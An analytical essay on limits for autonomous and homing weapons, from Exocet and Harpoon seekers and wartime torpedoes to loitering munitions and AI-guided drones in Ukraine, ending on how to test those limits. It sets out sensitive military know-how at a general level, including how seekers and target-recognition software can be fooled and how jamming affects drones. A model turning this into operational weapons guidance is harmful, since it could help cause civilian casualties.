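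Redirecting a missile in flight brings a risk that early Tomahawks didn't have. Planners may have spent days checking the original target, but a crew might pick a new one in minutes while the missile burns fuel. A sensible precaution is to check several alternative targets before launch and restrict the crew to those.

### How a missile finds a moving ship

A ship will have moved by the time a missile arrives, so a stored location is not enough to hit it. An anti-ship missile therefore flies to where the crew expects the ship to be and only then turns on its seeker, typically a small radar. The seeker locks on to a suitable echo, and the missile steers into the object that produced it.

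*Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) gives figures for the French-built Exocet missiles that Argentina used in the 1982 Falklands War. They flew about ten miles a minute, and their seekers switched on about five miles from the target's expected position. A missile fired from 30 miles away flew for about three minutes and searched for a target only in the last half minute. It could not lock on to anything it passed before then.

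The area the seeker covers depends on when it switches on. Suppose, for illustration, that it sweeps 20 degrees to either side. If it switches on five miles out, it covers a wedge of about 9 square miles that is 3.6 miles wide at the far end. If it switches on ten miles out, the wedge is twice as wide at the far end and covers about 35 square miles.

Switching the seeker on late leaves fewer other ships in view, but it works only if the target hasn't moved far. A ship moving at 30 miles an hour covers a mile and a half in three minutes, which keeps it inside the narrower sweep. The American Harpoon missile takes nearly six minutes to fly its nominal range of 65 miles. In that time the same ship could move almost three miles and leave the sweep, so the seeker would have to switch on earlier and cover roughly four times the area. A longer flight usually means a wider search, even with the same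 seeker.

Crews try to fire when the intended target is the only thing the seeker will find. Scharre and Horowitz stress that this depends on tactics and procedures as well as the missile's specifications. Two accidents show what can happen when the seeker finds something else.

### Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, two Argentine navy jets attacked the British carrier group off the Falkland Islands with two Exocet missiles. On radar, the pilots saw two large ships behind a smaller one. Brooks, a former officer of the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, concludes that they probably aimed at the aircraft carrier HMS Hermes. The pilots fired from within 30 miles and turned away.

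The frigate HMS Ambuscade lay close to the missiles' path. Her crew fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce a large false echo on radar. In Brooks's reconstruction, the missiles probably locked on to the chaff for a moment, flew through it and had to find a new target. By then Hermes was pointing her bow at them, so her radar echo was smaller. Atlantic Conveyor was side-on, and the missiles hit her. The attack killed twelve people (three naval ratings and nine Merchant Navy officers and men), according to The London Gazette.

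Accounts differ on the details. Early British accounts held that the Argentine pilots had fired at Ambuscade. Brooks also found that Hermes had ordered the container ship on to the heading that exposed her side, although the plan was to turn her stern to the missiles. He suspects that somebody garbled the order. But the official version doesn't conflict with his on what the seekers did. Peter Blaker, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and had locked on to Atlantic Conveyor "at the edge of their search area" (Hansard, 1983).

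The limits on area and number worked. The missiles struck inside the area they were searching, and the attack ended once they had exploded. But they hit the wrong ship, because their seekers could not tell a container ship from an aircraft carrier.

Argentina had little reason to regret the mistake, because Atlantic Conveyor was carrying helicopters and military stores. The commander of the British land forces considered her the most serious loss of the war. (A Ministry of Defence minute, *Logistic implication of the loss of MV Atlantic Conveyor*, said that the loss "should not be regarded as catastrophic", but it left out the helicopters.) But a neutral ferry in the same position might well have drawn the missiles too.

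The defenders' chaff worked, so the outcome no longer depended on the pilots' aim but on what else was nearby. Five days later, chaff deceived another Exocet, which fell into the sea between two British warships, according to the Royal Naval Association's *Missile attack misses British carriers*. Anyone who fires a homing missile at a well-defended ship should therefore assume that it may search for a second target, and consider what that target could be.

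### Jagvivek

On 12 December 1988, a US Navy F/A-18 fired a practice Harpoon at a hulk in a missile range northwest of Hawaii. The missile instead hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed a crewman. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports that the jet had fired from beyond visual range of both ships. The navy, quoted in the Deseret News' *Navy Missile Accidentally Hits Indian Merchant Ship, Killing 1* (1988), said the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path for its seeker to home in on it.

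The navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean to merchant ships and given four days' notice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. It also searched for ships and aircraft before firing as standard practice, and a navy spokesman found it hard to believe that nobody had done so that day.

The navy said Jagvivek was in restricted waters. Her captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said he had steered a course the missile range gave him, and that the range had told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the missile hit.

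If he was right, people on the range knew about the ship and still let a jet fire towards her. If the navy was right, a notice had failed to keep a merchant ship out of dangerous waters. Either way, the ship's only protection was the effort to keep her away from the missile, because its seeker couldn't distinguish a freighter from a hulk. A ship's crew can also misjudge how much safety distance gives them, because a Harpoon flies ten nautical miles in about a minute, while a freighter at 15 knots takes 40 minutes to cover the same distance.

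The limit on force worked. The missile carried no explosive, so it wrecked only part of the superstructure, and the ship reached Honolulu without help. A live warhead might have killed many of the crew.

Jagvivek is in some ways the more worrying case, although fewer people died, because no enemy was firing chaff or jamming. The navy had chosen the place, the time and the target, and the missile could go wrong only within a few minutes.

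### Longer searches and better recognition

The TASM, a withdrawn anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, had a radar guidance system very similar to the Harpoon's, according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. Crews launched it in the general direction of a distant ship. Some distance short of the ship's expected position, it began to weave from side to side, using a receiver to search for enemy radar signals and its own radar to find a ship to lock on to.

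The TASM differed from the Harpoon mainly in the length of its search. In half an hour, a ship travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point within an area of about 2,000 square kilometres. If there were one civilian vessel for every 500 square kilometres, that area would contain four on average, while the area the ship could reach in six minutes would usually contain none. The receiver would have helped to tell a warship from a freighter, but a warship can switch its radars off. The navy never fired a TASM in combat and withdrew the missile in the 1990s.

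A seeker that recognises types of ship could make such a long-range shot safer. The current American missile LRASM uses satellite-aided navigation to reach a general target area and can change its route on the way, according to The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*. It carries a library of enemy targets. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, LRASM's makers designed it to combine several sensors and pick out a particular ship in a convoy or a busy shipping lane.

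If that works, a freighter like Jagvivek would be much safer, because a large echo would no longer be enough to make her a target. But these descriptions cover only what the missile is meant to do, and they include no error rate. The design also makes the missile less dependent on outside surveillance, so crews could fire it knowing less about what is in the area. The War Zone reports that the programme dropped a plan for attacks on land in order to work on range and the target library. Longer range means more sea to search and more ships the missile could mistake for its target, so better recognition may only offset the added risk.

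Whether LRASM is autonomous depends partly on the order its crew gives. If the crew has found a particular destroyer and sends the missile to attack it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the crew knows only that destroyers of that type may be in the area, the missile, rather than the crew, selects which ship to attack.

Fresher information is another remedy. The navy is again giving some Tomahawks a seeker for attacking ships. Defense-Aerospace's *Retrofit Push Adds Anti-Ship Terminal Homing to Tomahawks* cites industry sources who say that closer links to the fleet's networks will provide current data on the target's movements and so bring the seeker to the right area. An update five minutes before arrival would cut the 2,000 square kilometres to about 55. If jamming blocks the update, the area is still 2,000 square kilometres, so planners have to decide before launch whether the missile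 should then search or dive into the sea.

### Torpedoes with ceilings and floors

Torpedo designers in the Second World War could not build a seeker that recognised a ship, but they found limits that worked without that ability. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped to attack submerged submarines, had four underwater microphones around its body and steered towards the loudest noise. A friendly destroyer's propellers would have attracted it as readily as a U-boat's.

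The designers therefore limited how close to the surface the torpedo could run. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, if it rose above a depth of about 40 feet, its depth control took over from the microphones and brought it back down. This protected friendly ships, but also any U-boat that stayed on the surface.

The Mark 24 homing torpedo sank 37 submarines. Its battery lasted about 15 minutes, enough for some 5,000 metres, according to the World War II Database's *Mark 24 file photo*. Allied aircrews also avoided dropping homing torpedoes when working with friendly warships. One such torpedo chased the British aircraft carrier HMS Biter.

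Other torpedoes needed different limits because their own side was in a different place.

| Torpedo | Launched by | Main limit | Whom the limit protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark 24 (US, 1943) | Aircraft, against submerged submarines | A ceiling at about 40 feet | Friendly ships on the surface |
| Zaunkönig (Germany, 1943) | U-boats, against ships | Seeker off for the first 400 metres | The U-boat that fired it |
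| Mark 27 (US, 1944) | Submarines, against escort ships | A floor, below which it would not home | The submarine that fired it, once it had dived |
| Mark 35 (US, post-war) | Ships and submarines | A run to the target area before searching, a ceiling and a floor, and a device against circling | The vessel that fired it |

The Mark 27 torpedo began as a barely modified Mark 24. Its designers kept the homing system but replaced the depth ceiling, which had protected surface ships, with a depth floor. The Mark 27 could then attack surface ships, and it sank 24.

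These limits worked because depth or distance separated friends from enemies. Nothing as simple separates a warship from a freighter on a busy sea, and a ceiling on how high a torpedo can rise does not protect a friendly submarine.

### Torpedoes that circled back

Limits on when and where a torpedo homes offer little protection if its steering fails. On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired her last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* reports that the torpedo curved sharply to the left, broke the surface and came round in a circle. Tang's captain called for emergency speed and put the rudder over, but the torpedo hit the stern. It struck about 20 seconds after firing, and 78 men died, according to USSVI's *USS Tang SS 306 Lost Boat*; nine survived.

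The torpedo was a Mark 18, which had no seeker, so it was not homing on Tang. The men on the bridge could see it and understood at once what was wrong, but they could not stop it and could only try to move the submarine. The crew had checked this last torpedo carefully, and 22 of the 23 others they fired on that patrol had hit enemy ships.

An explosion destroyed another American submarine, Tullibee, on 26 March 1944, about a minute after she fired two torpedoes at a convoy. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tullibee I (SS-284)*, the only survivor, Clifford Kuykendall, concluded that one of them had circled back and hit her. He ruled out the Japanese escorts because Tullibee's crew knew where they were. His reasoning is plausible but less certain than the eyewitness account from Tang. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, accepts his conclusion and adds that the navy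 never fully fixed another torpedo, the Mark 14, which also tended to circle.

German commanders also worried that their acoustic torpedo could home in on the U-boat that fired it, so they told captains to dive deep after firing. Some writers have blamed a returning torpedo for the loss of U-972, but nobody has found the wreck, and Allied warships may have sunk the boat.

A torpedo that turns can complete its minimum run while still close to the submarine, because the run is measured by distance travelled. According to NavWeaps, the US Navy asked after the war for a separate safeguard in the Mark 35 to keep the torpedo from turning back on the vessel that launched it.

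### The argument from precedent

Work concludes from this history that American weapons have completed attacks by themselves for eight decades and have proved effective, reliable and safe. He uses the record to argue against any rule requiring constant supervision.

The record is impressive compared with that of unguided weapons. Work notes that half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from where the crews aimed them. Commanders sent as many as 1,000 bombers to be sure of hitting a target. Even a Tomahawk that nobody can recall is far less dangerous to a city than such a raid, and people can aim it at a single building. The case for doing without a supervisor is strong when the target is fixed and people have checked it carefully.

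It is also strong for a submerged submarine in the open ocean, where there is almost nothing else to hit. People now take this kind of self-guidance for granted. In March 2026, an American torpedo sank the Iranian warship Dena. Sharma's *Iranian warship sunk by US torpedo participated in Indian drill* quotes Iran's foreign minister as complaining that the ship was struck without warning in international waters. That complaint was about the human decision to attack, not the torpedo's self-guidance.

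The argument is weaker for weapons that search, because most of the eight decades concern weapons fired at something a person had already found. The United States has mostly built and tested searching weapons, then decided against them. TASM never saw combat, and neither LOCAAS nor Tacit Rainbow, a munition designed to loiter and attack radars, entered service. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz could find only one operational loitering munition that chose its own targets, the Israeli Harpy.

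Work knows this, and he cites LOCAAS as proof that the Pentagon will refuse a weapon it considers too risky. But this example weakens the broader argument from precedent. If the record is good partly because officials rejected the riskier designs, it supports continuing to judge each weapon separately but can't show that the next one is safe.

The argument is also weaker where targets mix with civilians. Jagvivek was one freighter near one hulk on a closed range, and the limits still failed to protect the ship. On a road or in a harbour there are far more chances for the same mistake, and a notice to mariners can't clear away the people there.

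Like Lewis, Work hopes that AI will reduce cases of mistaken identity, which he says caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In 2017, SIPRI found that the performance of automatic target recognition fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The technology has improved a great deal since then, but anyone who relies on that improvement needs evidence of how the new software performs where it will operate. The record of an older weapon such as the Mark 24, which sank 37 submarines, does not show that a drone can tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

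## Loitering munitions and AI-guided drones: when the weapon searches for longer and recognises targets by learning

People usually fire a homing missile or torpedo because they have found a target, but they can launch a loitering munition before finding one. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how operators mark out an area, the munition flies there, and its sensors look for objects that match a target profile, such as a tank or a type of radar. The operators have approved a kind of target in that area rather than a particular tank, and they may not know where or when the attack will happen.

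An officer who approves an attack on one tank can look at what is beside it. If the approval instead covers any tank in a valley until noon, the officer has to judge, at launch, every tank that might be there and everything that might be near it. By eleven o'clock a tank crew may have surrendered or parked next to a clinic, and the munition will still attack if it recognises the vehicle as a tank.

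The longer a loitering munition flies, the more the situation can change after a commander launches it. IAI, the Israeli company that makes the Harpy, advertises a flight time of nine hours, more than three times the minimum that Scharre and Horowitz worked out from its range and speed. A commander who launches one at dawn may be approving an attack in the middle of the afternoon. The Harpy does respond to one such change, in that it can break off its dive and go back to circling if the target radar switches off.

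IAI's later Harop adds a camera and a two-way data link. Its operators can choose the area, redirect the munition in flight, look at the target before approving the attack, and call off the dive. They can do this only while the link works. Bode and Watts could not verify how armies use either weapon.

### A study of 24 loitering munitions

Bode (University of Southern Denmark) and Watts (Royal Holloway, University of London) studied how much control operators keep over these weapons. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired, and examined how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Their sources were public, mainly manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry press releases and news reports.

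All 24 munitions could do at least some of their own navigation. Most makers said that an operator had to approve each strike, and most of the munitions let the operator call off an attack. But at least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets, and Bode and Watts conclude that the munitions appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further approval. In a shorter account for the Red Cross's law blog, they quote the head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

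They also found that targets had changed since the first loitering munitions, which attacked radars. Of the 24 in the catalogue, 14 could attack people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. The anti-personnel models could fly for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a 5-kilometre radius covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850, so these weapons need very different limits on area.

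Bode and Watts argue that these developments have already reduced the quality of human control. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about targets, because brochures describe what companies hope to sell. They acknowledge that makers exaggerate autonomy to impress buyers and play it down at the United Nations, and that public sources don't show which functions soldiers switch on. Still, if a munition already has the sensors and software to attack without approval, the requirement for approval may be only a setting, which a government under pressure could change without buying a new weapon.

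### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case involves the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, and shows how hard such a change is to detect. The Kargu-2 weighs 7 kilograms, has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for half an hour. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a report of more than 500 pages on the civil war in Libya between forces allied with the government and those of General Khalifa Haftar. One paragraph concerned an attack on Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys in March 2020.

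The panel wrote that drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had hunted down these forces. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". News organisations around the world reported the incident as the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon.

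STM, the drone's maker, denied this. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, and a spokesperson called the panel's information speculative and unverified. But before the UN report, STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon and stressed the operator's role. Bode and Watts think the drone itself probably didn't change.

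Federico Borsari, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, gives more weight to the denial. He points out that the panel offered no evidence that the drone had attacked autonomously. He also says that an engineer who worked on the Kargu told him privately that its programming does not allow attacks without human supervision, though the engineer, like the company, had a reason to say so.

The panel did not state which mode the drones were in, or whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. An attack without "data connectivity" could also mean that an operator picked a truck and then lost the link, and the drone kept following the truck and attacked it. The word "find" suggests a search, but the panel did not describe one. STM's old advertising makes it plausible that the Kargu-2 could choose targets by itself in 2020, but no public evidence shows that it did.

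### Recognising a target by learning

The Harpy finds its target with a radio receiver. Operators choose the area and a range of radio frequencies before launch. Borsari argues in his CEPA article that the weapon is predictable because it can't change either, but he accepts that it could still harm bystanders. An engineer can write down exactly what will attract it, and a planner can then look for other transmitters on those frequencies in that area, though the search may miss some.

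A drone that recognises trucks with a camera relies on software that learns from examples instead of following a rule someone wrote. Developers show the software thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts itself until its own labels mostly agree with theirs. It may learn something they didn't intend. For example, if most of the military trucks in the pictures were on muddy tracks, the software may partly rely on mud to recognise a truck. ARI emphasises that even the designers may not be able to trace why such software gives a particular answer, whereas engineers can trace an error in an older system such as Patriot through its written rules.

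The software can also do badly in a new place. ARI gives the example of a model that learned from overhead pictures of Houston and would struggle with pictures of Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. People can also cause errors deliberately. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes how researchers put a little tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. In another demonstration, a vision system identified a piece of fruit as an iPod because it had a handwritten "iPod" label. Newer software may not fall for those tricks, but an army trying to protect its trucks will look for other ways to fool it.

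A target list confines a learned system less well than it confines a radar seeker. Leaving buses off the list does not stop the drone from attacking a bus it has labelled as a truck. To know how well the list protects civilians, a planner would need to know everything the software might mistake for a truck, and no such inventory exists.

A camera has an advantage over a radio receiver because it can show what surrounds the target. The Harpy can't tell whether a radar stands in a field or on the roof of a hospital, but a drone with good image recognition might. Image recognition may therefore make fewer mistakes on average than a radar seeker, but its mistakes may be harder to foresee. Limits that don't rely on recognition, such as an almost empty search area, a short flight and a small number of weapons, then have to provide more of the protection.

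### The last 500 metres

The most common use of AI guidance in Ukraine leaves the software much less to decide. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that many drones in the war have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. According to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, a pilot finds a target on the video feed and marks it, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails.

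Jamming is the main reason for this. Pilots often lose the signal just before impact because of Russian interference, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The link can also fail without jamming. Ukraine's Hornet drone communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellites.

An attack near the village of Borysivka, on the Russian border, shows how the software can complete a strike after the crew loses contact with the drone. A Russian drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses, and jamming had stopped two attacks with ordinary drones. A Ukrainian crew then tried a Bumblebee, made by a company run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (2026), the navigator checked the picture against a digital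 map before the pilot locked on to the building and handed control to the software. The crew lost contact as the drone dived, but the drone hit the outer wall and exploded. Nobody knows whether it hurt any of the soldiers inside.

*Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes another strike, in November 2025, that a drone finished after losing its link. Ukraine says some of the drones in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 also finished their strikes after losing their links.

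These drones are semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. They have little freedom after that. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If its camera sees 20 degrees to either side, it can see less than a tenth of a square kilometre of ground within that distance. With five vehicles per square kilometre, that area would usually contain no vehicle except the target.

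The pilot may still have marked the wrong vehicle, or the software may lose the right one behind a tree and lock onto another next to it. The lock also follows a moving target, and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour goes about 250 metres in those 18 seconds, which could take it from an open road into a market. If the link has failed, nobody can stop the attack in any of these cases.

The protection depends heavily on how close the drone is to the target when the software takes over. If it took over at 5 kilometres instead of 500 metres, the flight without a pilot would last ten times as long and the area of ground in view would be 100 times as large. The pilot would also have a much poorer picture of the target when marking it. Jamming gives armies a reason to keep moving the handover further from the target, so commanders need to treat that distance as a separate limit and decide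 who may change it.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands without radio. The cable lets a person control the drone until impact, but its length limits the drone's range.

### Drones that search an area

Much less is public about drones that look for their own targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them on to the Russian military targets they find. Teslova (2026) adds in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that the software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. The targets have included supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea.

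Zhluktenko, however, told Business Insider that every system now in use keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. Both accounts could be accurate. The Hornet has a satellite link, so on some missions a crew could choose a target from the trucks the software points out. On other missions, or after losing the link, the crew could leave the choice to the software. Nobody has published how often each happens.

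Other reports give a mixed picture of how much these weapons can do without a pilot. The company X-Drone makes software that lets a drone hunt for a fixed target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot, according to Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* (2026). In May 2026, Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* described AI in Ukrainian weapons as still at an early stage and most useful for helping pilots spot targets such as a camouflaged tank in a wood.

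Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses a small Nvidia computer to fly and select targets by itself. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) says the drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, probably because Ukraine jams satellite navigation so effectively.

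Searching an area leaves far more to the software than guiding a drone over the last 500 metres to its target does. Suppose a drone flies 160 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour and then searches a square with sides of 10 kilometres. It arrives more than an hour and a half after anyone last checked the plan. The square is over 1,000 times as large as the ground ahead of a drone 500 metres from its target. At the same density of five vehicles per square kilometre, the square contains 500 vehicles, and the software may have to judge each one correctly.

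A long flight can also put the drone over the wrong area. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a self-guided drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. For this reason, he expects operators to remain necessary. He wants a person to bring the drone to the target area first, even if it then searches on its own.

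### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had sent the drone to that station. Ukrainian officials and drone experts said that its software then selected the target there, most likely the propane tanks.

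The evidence is better than in Libya. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists what investigators found in the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The drones had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator, so they could not receive commands by radio. About six had flown together, and none was transmitting. Because the computer was not encrypted, the investigators could read the stored terrain pictures and the code for the kinds of target it would attack. The wreckage of a Kargu-2 might not show who chose the target, because a Kargu-2 can fly with or without an operator's help.

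The account still comes largely from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other drones contained its computer, but the newspaper published no pictures of wreckage from the drone that killed the three people.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such strikes leave machines to decide what is a legitimate target. In this case, people made the most important part of that decision by sending a weapon to a petrol station in a city. The software could choose among a few objects on one site, a much narrower choice than a Hornet has if it searches a stretch of road.

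The drone also didn't reach whatever target it had selected. According to The Insider, it hit a wall after failing to steer around a building near the station. A rule against sending these drones into cities would have saved the victims. Better recognition of propane tanks or a smaller search area would not have, because the victims were already beside the target.

The uses of AI in these drones differ mainly in what they leave to the software.

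| Use | What a person chooses | What the software chooses | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help for the pilot | The target and the moment of attack | Which objects to highlight on the screen | The most useful role so far, as Dnes.bg reported in May 2026 |
| Guidance over the last stretch | The particular target | The path to it | Many drones in the war, according to Mother Jones |
| Attack on a chosen site | The site | The object to hit there | Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Ukraine |
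| Area search | An area and kinds of target | Which objects to attack | An outside expert's account of the Hornet; disputed by a Ukrainian analyst |

### How many, and how often they are wrong

Drones that choose their own targets are a small share of the millions in this war, McAuliffe writes, and no reliable count of them exists. The much larger figures for drones in general are weak evidence about autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said that drones cause about 95 percent of Russian casualties at the front, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* puts the share at 70 to 80 percent for both sides. VTC News notes that people still fly the drones that cause most of these casualties.

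Public figures on how often these weapons succeed are poor, and figures on their mistakes are worse. The Bumblebee's maker reported more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but a count of flights does not show how many drones hit something or whether it was the right target. The three attacks at Borysivka suggest that the software helps against jamming, but three are far too few to give a success rate. In Zaporizhzhia some of the Russian drones did not explode, but officials gave no total from which to calculate a failure rate.

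Borsari's CEPA article reports that the best object-detection software then available scored 65 percent for "mean average precision" in the laboratory, on the most popular benchmark. The score reflects both missed objects and false detections, so it doesn't mean that 35 percent of attacks would hit the wrong target. The software has since improved. A planner would need to know how often a particular drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one on the road where it will fly, and no army has published that.

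Casualty figures don't measure how well a drone's guidance works. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, and a UN report says that semi-autonomous drones carried out some of those strikes. But someone who deliberately aims a drone at a market causes casualties even if the software makes no error.

### Thousands of copies

Giving each drone only one warhead does little to limit the damage a large fleet of cheap, identical drones could do. The Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and Ukraine may send Hornets by the hundred. If all the drones in a fleet run the same software, a shared fault could make all of them attack the wrong thing.

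Suppose 300 drones search a supply road after the first snow of winter, and their software was trained on few pictures of snow. If it labels every snow-covered lorry as a military truck, the drones could make up to 300 wrong attacks in an afternoon without any drone exceeding its own limit. Sending 30 first and checking what they hit before sending the rest would reduce the maximum to 30.

That check works only if someone can see the results. A drone with neither an antenna nor a cable sends nothing back, so its owners may learn what it hit only from the enemy or the news. At Borysivka, a second drone filmed the impact. An army that launches drones in waves could require a similar observer for each wave and a pause until someone has watched the footage. The pause would give real supply trucks time to get away, so commanders may be reluctant to order it.

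Using software from two companies would help if the two programs failed in different ways. But if both learned from the same footage of Russian vehicles, and that footage included too little snow, both may fail to recognise vehicles in snow.

An enemy can also make many drones fail in the same way. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the target types from a computer they recovered after an attack. The enemy can experiment on any drone that fails to explode, and a disguise that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Encryption would make this harder. A software update could quickly correct the weakness across the fleet, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

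### Drones that come back

Most of these weapons are single-use, so if a munition runs low on fuel before finding a target, its owners lose it anyway. This gives them a reason to widen the target profile so that it finds something. Owners of a drone that can return don't have this reason, because a fruitless search uses only fuel. According to Brookings, some loitering munitions can already land without exploding and fly again.

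The same ability lets a commander send the drone on patrol before any fighting starts. Brookings compares a loitering munition to an airborne mine whose danger ends with its flight. If drones can land, refuel and take turns, they differ less from ordinary mines, because a few of them could keep a border under armed watch for months.

Small risks add up over such a period. Suppose that 20 armed drones each fly two patrols a day, and that each patrol has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an unintended engagement. They fly 14,600 patrols in a year, so the expected number of unintended engagements is about 1.5. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 77 percent. An error rate that might be excellent in wartime would probably lead to an unintended attack on a peaceful border within a year.

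A neighbour's routine actions could also set off an attack. In the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, Azerbaijan reportedly turned old Antonov biplanes into remotely piloted decoys. As Bode and Watts recount, Armenian crews tracked the biplanes with their radars, and Harops then homed in on the radars. Azerbaijan wanted those radars destroyed, but air defence crews also switch on radars in peacetime when a stray aircraft comes near. If an autonomous radar-seeking weapon were patrolling the other side of the border at that moment, it could attack a radar that was switched on only as a routine precaution.

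A time limit on each flight does nothing about this, because the next drone takes off as the last one lands. It is safer to keep the drones' weapons locked on patrol until a person unlocks them, and to have the drones fly home if they lose contact. But if an enemy attacks first and jams the link, the drones can't shoot back.

### Do the old limits carry over?

Scharre's 2016 statement that autonomous weapons generally did not exist is now out of date. Ukraine has described Russian drones that select targets by themselves, and, according to Meduza, Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that do the same. The new weapons are also much cheaper than the Harpy, and some search for ordinary objects such as trucks and tanks of gas. The accounts from Ukraine mostly concern single-use drones. The reusable drone Scharre described, which returns to base and can attack many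 times without approval, is much harder to find in the public record.

In his CEPA article, Borsari is fairly confident that familiar limits can manage the risk. He expects armies to let weapons choose targets mainly where they have plenty of reliable training data and can easily tell military objects from civilian ones, such as in attacks on air defences. He thinks removing the operator may not be a problem in itself if the weapon has the same information and firm rules the operator would have had, and can't override those rules. He also cites Andree-Anne Melancon's argument that how people select targets matters more than the technology. The case of the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia supports her argument but counts against his expectation about where armies will use these weapons.

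ARI gives reasons to doubt that experience with older weapons transfers. Patriot and Aegis follow written rules in fairly well-defined conditions, whereas armies now want software trained on data to pick out vehicles and people on the ground and in cities. ARI also points out that the best reason to give a weapon autonomy is that its communications link may break, but nobody can correct the weapon when that happens.

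Bode and Watts want states to apply the old limits on the area and duration of these weapons' operations, to require a person to assess each target in real time, and to ban machine learning from targeting altogether. That ban would be very broad and, depending on how states worded it, could cover software that only highlights a tank for a pilot, or that stays locked on a target over the last 500 metres after a person has chosen it.

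Physical limits such as battery life still work well on these weapons because they never depended on the seeker. Limits on area still work only if the area contains very little that the software could mistake for a target. Target lists work badly because engineers can no longer write down what the software recognises as each target on the list. When drones are cheap, limiting how many may search at once matters more than limiting each to one attack.

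Drones that search by themselves can therefore be acceptable in some settings, for example when they are sent in small waves along a military supply road that civilians have left, and another drone films each wave. None of these limits seems enough to make them acceptable on a busy road or in a city, where a person should pick the particular target and the software should take over only for the last few seconds.

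## Testing whether the limits hold

Before an army sends drones to search a supply road, it can test how often they attack the wrong object. It can also test whether a drone that fails will still stay inside its area, come down on time and make no more attacks than its limits allow.

Showing that the limits hold often takes far fewer trials, because testers don't have to wait for a fault. If a seeker misidentifies something once in 10,000 flights, testers would need about 10,000 flights to see whether the area limit holds when that happens. They can instead test the limit on every flight by putting a valid-looking target just outside the boundary. Some physical limits need hardly any trials. For example, testers can check how many missiles a drone carries by counting them.

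### What a run of flawless trials proves

If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

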